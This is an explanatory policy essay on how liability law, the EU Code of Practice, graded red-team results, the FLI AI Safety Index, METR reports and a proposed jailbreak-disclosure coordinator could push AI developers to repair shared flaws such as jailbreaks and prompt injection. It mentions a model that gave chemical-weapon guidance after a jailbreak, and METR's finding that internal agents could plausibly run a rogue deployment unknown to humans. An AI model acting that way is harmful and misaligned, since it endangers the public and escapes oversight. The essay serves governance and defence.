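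Suppose that none of five AI developers uses a filter that would cost each of them $2 million a year. The filter would cut the harm from each developer's model from $10 million a year to $1 million. If industry custom decided the case, no developer would be liable. A court that followed the 1932 ruling would compare the $2 million cost with the $9 million of harm the filter would prevent, and would find all five liable. Each developer's penalty would not depend on what the others did, because neither figure does.

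If one developer repaired the flaw, people suing the others could still use that repair to show that a precaution exists and roughly what it costs. They could also cite FAR.AI's claim that known defences exist for every weakness it found.

But under this kind of liability, a developer pays for harm from a flaw only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. If the best defence against prompt injection cost $8 million a year and prevented only $4 million of harm, a developer could reasonably go without it. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the developer should have limited what its agent could do, or not sold it at all.

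Lost cargo is also much easier to price than most of the harm AI does. And when a criminal uses a jailbreak, the developer can blame the criminal. Kierans and colleagues answer that defence by comparing AI to nuclear power, where operators who fail to secure their plants remain liable for harm that third parties cause. They propose that AI companies bear similar responsibility for misuse of their models, but they are not describing how courts treat AI.

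Liability is weakest against the largest harms because a developer can't lose more than it has. For example, if a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million a year. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 creates a similar gap for the US nuclear industry by capping liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, however large the damage.

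Insurers could make a flaw costly before anyone is harmed. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern their risks, not only by whether they meet the regulatory minimum. An AI developer that paid a higher premium because of its own model's weaknesses would have a reason to fix them even if its rivals paid the same.

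The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from finding out about its flaws. Barton-Cooper and his co-author, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because plaintiffs could later use the record to prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That doesn't show that xAI was afraid of being sued, because an understaffed safety team might respond the same way. But if courts counted an ignored report against the company, it would have less reason to ignore one.

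Developers evidently take liability seriously. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI retreated after a public backlash. Lawmakers can remove liability for every developer at once, or never create it, as when the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

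### Fixed limits and "no worse than" tests

A regulator can compare a model with a fixed limit or with another model. Suppose five developers' models each fail 20% of a safety test. A limit of 5% would bar all five from sale, but a rule that a new model must be no worse than one already on sale would allow them all, as well as next year's models if they fail just as often.

If one developer then cuts its failure rate to 5%, the second rule still doesn't require anything of the others, since they can keep comparing their models with the older ones. The repair would put pressure on them only if the rule compared each model with the best one available.

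The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains elements of all three approaches. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and what it calls *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers such as loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

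The main requirements are absolute, so a developer can't meet them by showing that its rivals' models are just as easy to jailbreak. The developer defines in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, and it must add a safety margin, partly in case somebody gets around its safeguards. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. The safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example.

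In an introductory passage, signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, which the code defines as going "beyond best practice". As in the tugboat ruling, doing what everyone else does may not be enough.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The code also has a comparison that is easier to pass. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing *reference model* for a particular risk. It then doesn't have to get independent evaluators to assess the new model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either.

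A model can serve as the reference only if:

- it went on sale before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has a report on it;
- the developer knows enough about how the model is built, what it can do and how it is protected;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

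The new model must not create a materially different danger. It must score no higher than the reference model on capability tests, except for negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference, such as in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

For the leading developers' newest models, these conditions largely prevent a shared flaw from becoming the standard. A new flagship model is normally more capable than its predecessors, so it doesn't qualify, however common its flaws are. Developers also can't easily use one another's models as references. Under the code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models, but it is assumed to know enough about a rival's model only if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, and competitors rarely share that much.

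The weak point is a developer's own older models, because one released before July 2025 can serve as the reference for a new model even if nobody has assessed it under the code. If attackers can easily jailbreak the older model, a new model that is no more capable and just as easy to jailbreak might count as similarly safe. A known flaw could be a good reason to reject the older model as a reference, but the developer is the first to decide whether it is. The developer has to justify its choice in its report to the AI Office, which would need to notice the problem and object.

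A reference model can also lose its status later, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that relied on the comparison then has six months to find another reference model or meet all the requirements it had skipped. During that time, its model could stay on sale without an outside evaluation.

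The exemption doesn't allow a developer to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. But it does reduce outside testing, so a developer is less likely to learn that a risk is greater than it thought.

Another exemption is more like the competitor clauses in developers' own rules. The code's requirements for protecting a model from theft don't apply if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better for free. But one company can exempt several competitors at once by publishing a powerful model. The code has no equivalent exemption for safeguards against misuse.

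### Who sets the limit, and who enforces it

Under the code, each developer chooses its own fixed limit, so the limit is only as strict as the developer makes it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers apply their thresholds unevenly. For some, crossing a threshold means stopping development or not releasing the model, while for others it means adding safeguards. Many also leave out the safety margin that the code requires. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw and both claim to have followed their own rules. Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, so she has an interest in seeing it applied strictly.

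Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle from older industries called "globally at least equivalent". Under it, a company may accept a higher risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. If regulators allowed this for AI, a developer could offset a weakness to prompt injection with better filters for biological weapons. The total risk might fall, but customers would still be exposed to prompt injection.

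If no model can meet a limit, developers may expect the regulator to waive it, as in the three-lab example. Ziosi and colleagues outline an approach from traditional safety engineering that avoids this problem. It sorts risks into three groups: those that nothing can justify, those that a company must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. Regulators could put prompt injection in the middle group. Developers could then keep selling agents, but each would have to show that it had taken every practicable step, even if its rivals had not.

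The EU code also has limited force. It doesn't cover every shared flaw, since a prompt injection that leaks one bank's files may do too little damage to count as a systemic risk. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, although the AI Act would still apply to it. Enforcement requires people who can challenge a developer's technical claims. When the code was published, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

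### "All models failed", or a score for each

Publishing test results can make a shared flaw hurt developers again, even without a regulator, but this depends on what testers publish. In a hypothetical test, attackers try 1,000 prompt injections on each of two developers' agents, and an agent passes only if every attack fails.

| Developer | Successful attacks | Pass-or-fail result | Graded result |
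|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 1,000 | Fail | 4% |
| B | 400 of 1,000 | Fail | 40% |

A newspaper given only the third column will report that all models failed, while one given the fourth can report that B's agent is ten times as easy to hijack as A's. If B then halves its failures to 200, its graded result falls to 20%, but its pass-or-fail result stays the same and gives B no credit for the improvement.

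However, scores alone can make A look too good. If attackers made a million attempts on A's agent and succeeded at the same rate, they would hijack it 40,000 times. Testers can correct this impression by publishing each score next to a fixed limit, such as 1%. Readers can then see that both developers miss the limit, and that B misses it by far more.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards, on the American scale from F to A+. The table gives the overall results and the grades for "existential safety", meaning how prepared a company is for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

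| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If the experts had graded on a curve, Anthropic would have received an A for coming first. Under the absolute standard it gets a C+, and readers can still see that it is well ahead of xAI. The standard has to be absolute because, as the last column shows, six of the nine companies fail. An F is a bad grade even when most companies get one, whereas we would learn very little about those six from a ranking.

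The index is a weaker guide to particular flaws. It covers policies, disclosures and research as well as test results, so a buyer can't infer from a low grade how easily an attacker could hijack a company's agent. Most of the evidence is public, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices, and the institute can't verify what companies claim.

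Companies can also dispute the standard. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral told Axios the approach penalises open models, whose customers can add their own controls. The article also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts are known for their concern about it. A company with a failing grade can use this background to dismiss the result, but a count of successful attacks is harder to dismiss.

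There is little evidence that the grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the institute observes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, so Meta may have been preparing for those. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he has an interest in saying so, and Axios reports no example.

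The index also records changes in the opposite direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, and some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. This was the index's fourth edition, so those companies knew they were being graded. Either the grades did them little harm, or they expected to lose more by holding back alone.

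### Naming developers without losing access to them

A developer may not invite back a tester that embarrasses it. METR seems to have dealt with this partly by reporting some results in private. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four took part voluntarily and let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public information about how staff used them.

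METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents its main finding for the four companies together. Their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human knowing. METR also wrote a private report for each company and gave the participants a say in how it used non-public evidence.

A joint finding makes it widely known that the four companies share the problem, but it gives none of them a reason to fear standing out. If shared flaws do license deployment, this kind of announcement would make that easier. METR states that it redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. So the arrangement probably didn't make the industry as a whole look safer than it was. But a bank or a senator who reads only the main finding can't tell which company has the most to fix.

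In return, METR saw things that the Future of Life Institute couldn't. For example, the institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A public ranking based on outside evidence may therefore put more pressure on a developer while missing the most serious problems.

It is hard to tell how often naming companies drives them away. For the 2026 index, xAI did not return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. It had ranked fourth in the previous edition, so a bad result doesn't obviously explain this. Z.ai, whose grades were also poor, did answer. The companies may have weighed the effort differently.

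Testers could name developers more freely if their access didn't depend on developers' goodwill. Under the EU code, a developer with a model on the market must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of their findings, which gives it about six weeks to prepare a fix before it is publicly named.

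Even so, the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt. Ziosi and colleagues describe assessments that companies called external although the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and decided its scope. In some cases the developer might also have been able to block negative results. Proposed remedies include paying for audits from a common fund, having regulators assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings. A developer would then gain little by refusing to work with a tester that had embarrassed it, because another tester would do the work instead.

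### A common date for the repair

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally tells the company in private, gives it a few months to fix the flaw and then publishes, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell all of them at once, as a centre called CERT/CC has done for software since 1988.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body for AI jailbreaks. It would work in four steps:

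1. Researchers and users report jailbreaks to it at any time of year.
2. It grades their severity on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It alerts all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, and gives the developers a limited time to make repairs.
4. It then helps the researcher publish, pays a reward from a fund supplied by the developers, and releases statistics that include how long each model took to fix.

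Suppose five developers learn on 1 March that the same jailbreak works on all their models, and they have 60 days to block it. At first, no developer looks worse than the others. If three of them have blocked it by 30 April, the other two have a flaw that those three don't, and anyone can see how long they left it. Each developer has to plan for this from the first day, because it doesn't know how fast its rivals will work.

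Researchers would currently struggle to do this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. It isn't clear that the non-disclosure agreements in their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks let a researcher warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI directly to CERT/CC, but developers can choose not to respond.

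Developers can change their rules quickly when they have a reason to. After the government had Fable 5 withdrawn, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anybody can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other developers, and publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remained closed, although the harm could be at least as great. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the difference came from outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. They are campaigning for more open channels, but the timing supports their conclusion.

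A deadline may not work if all five developers miss it. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons while every model was vulnerable would endanger the public, so the coordinator might grant an extension. If developers come to expect this, each has a reason to hope that the others will be late too. It would be better to withhold the method but publish the names of the developers, the severity of the flaw and the number of days since they learned of it. Attackers would learn little, and the developers would still face consequences for delay.

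Developers might also rush out weak repairs. One could block the exact wording of a jailbreak in two days, while another spent 50 days on a defence that also stopped hundreds of variations. The first would look 25 times faster, even if attackers got past its repair within the week. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to test each repair against new versions of the attack and count it as finished only when those failed too.

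### Deadlines for flaws that nobody can fully fix

Google has said that reporting programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that, with some methods, defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They are probably right about many jailbreaks, but Google's objection is much stronger for prompt injection. If a regulator demanded a complete fix within 90 days, every developer would either miss the deadline or claim that blocking one technique had solved the problem.

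A regulator could set a deadline for an achievable target, such as getting the success rate of new attacks below a stated level. Independent testers would have to choose the attacks and keep them secret until the test, since a developer could otherwise train its model on them. The regulator could lower the level each year as defences improve. A developer would then have to keep working on the flaw even if its model resisted attacks as well as its rivals' models did, and the regulator wouldn't need to pretend that the flaw could be eliminated.

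Developers can also limit the damage a successful attack can do. Suppose attackers try 10,000 prompt injections on agents that can each send up to $5,000, and 2% succeed. Those 200 attacks could cost customers $1 million. If agents needed a person's approval to send more than $50, the same attacks could take only $10,000 without approval. To get the same result by making the model more resistant, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.02%. Setting a spending limit requires no scientific advance, so the developer couldn't excuse missing the date by saying the problem is hard.

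If all the restrictions start on the same day, there is also no need for any developer to risk losing customers by introducing them first. This would work only if customers couldn't easily switch the restrictions off, and if the agent asked for approval rarely enough that people still read the request before they clicked.
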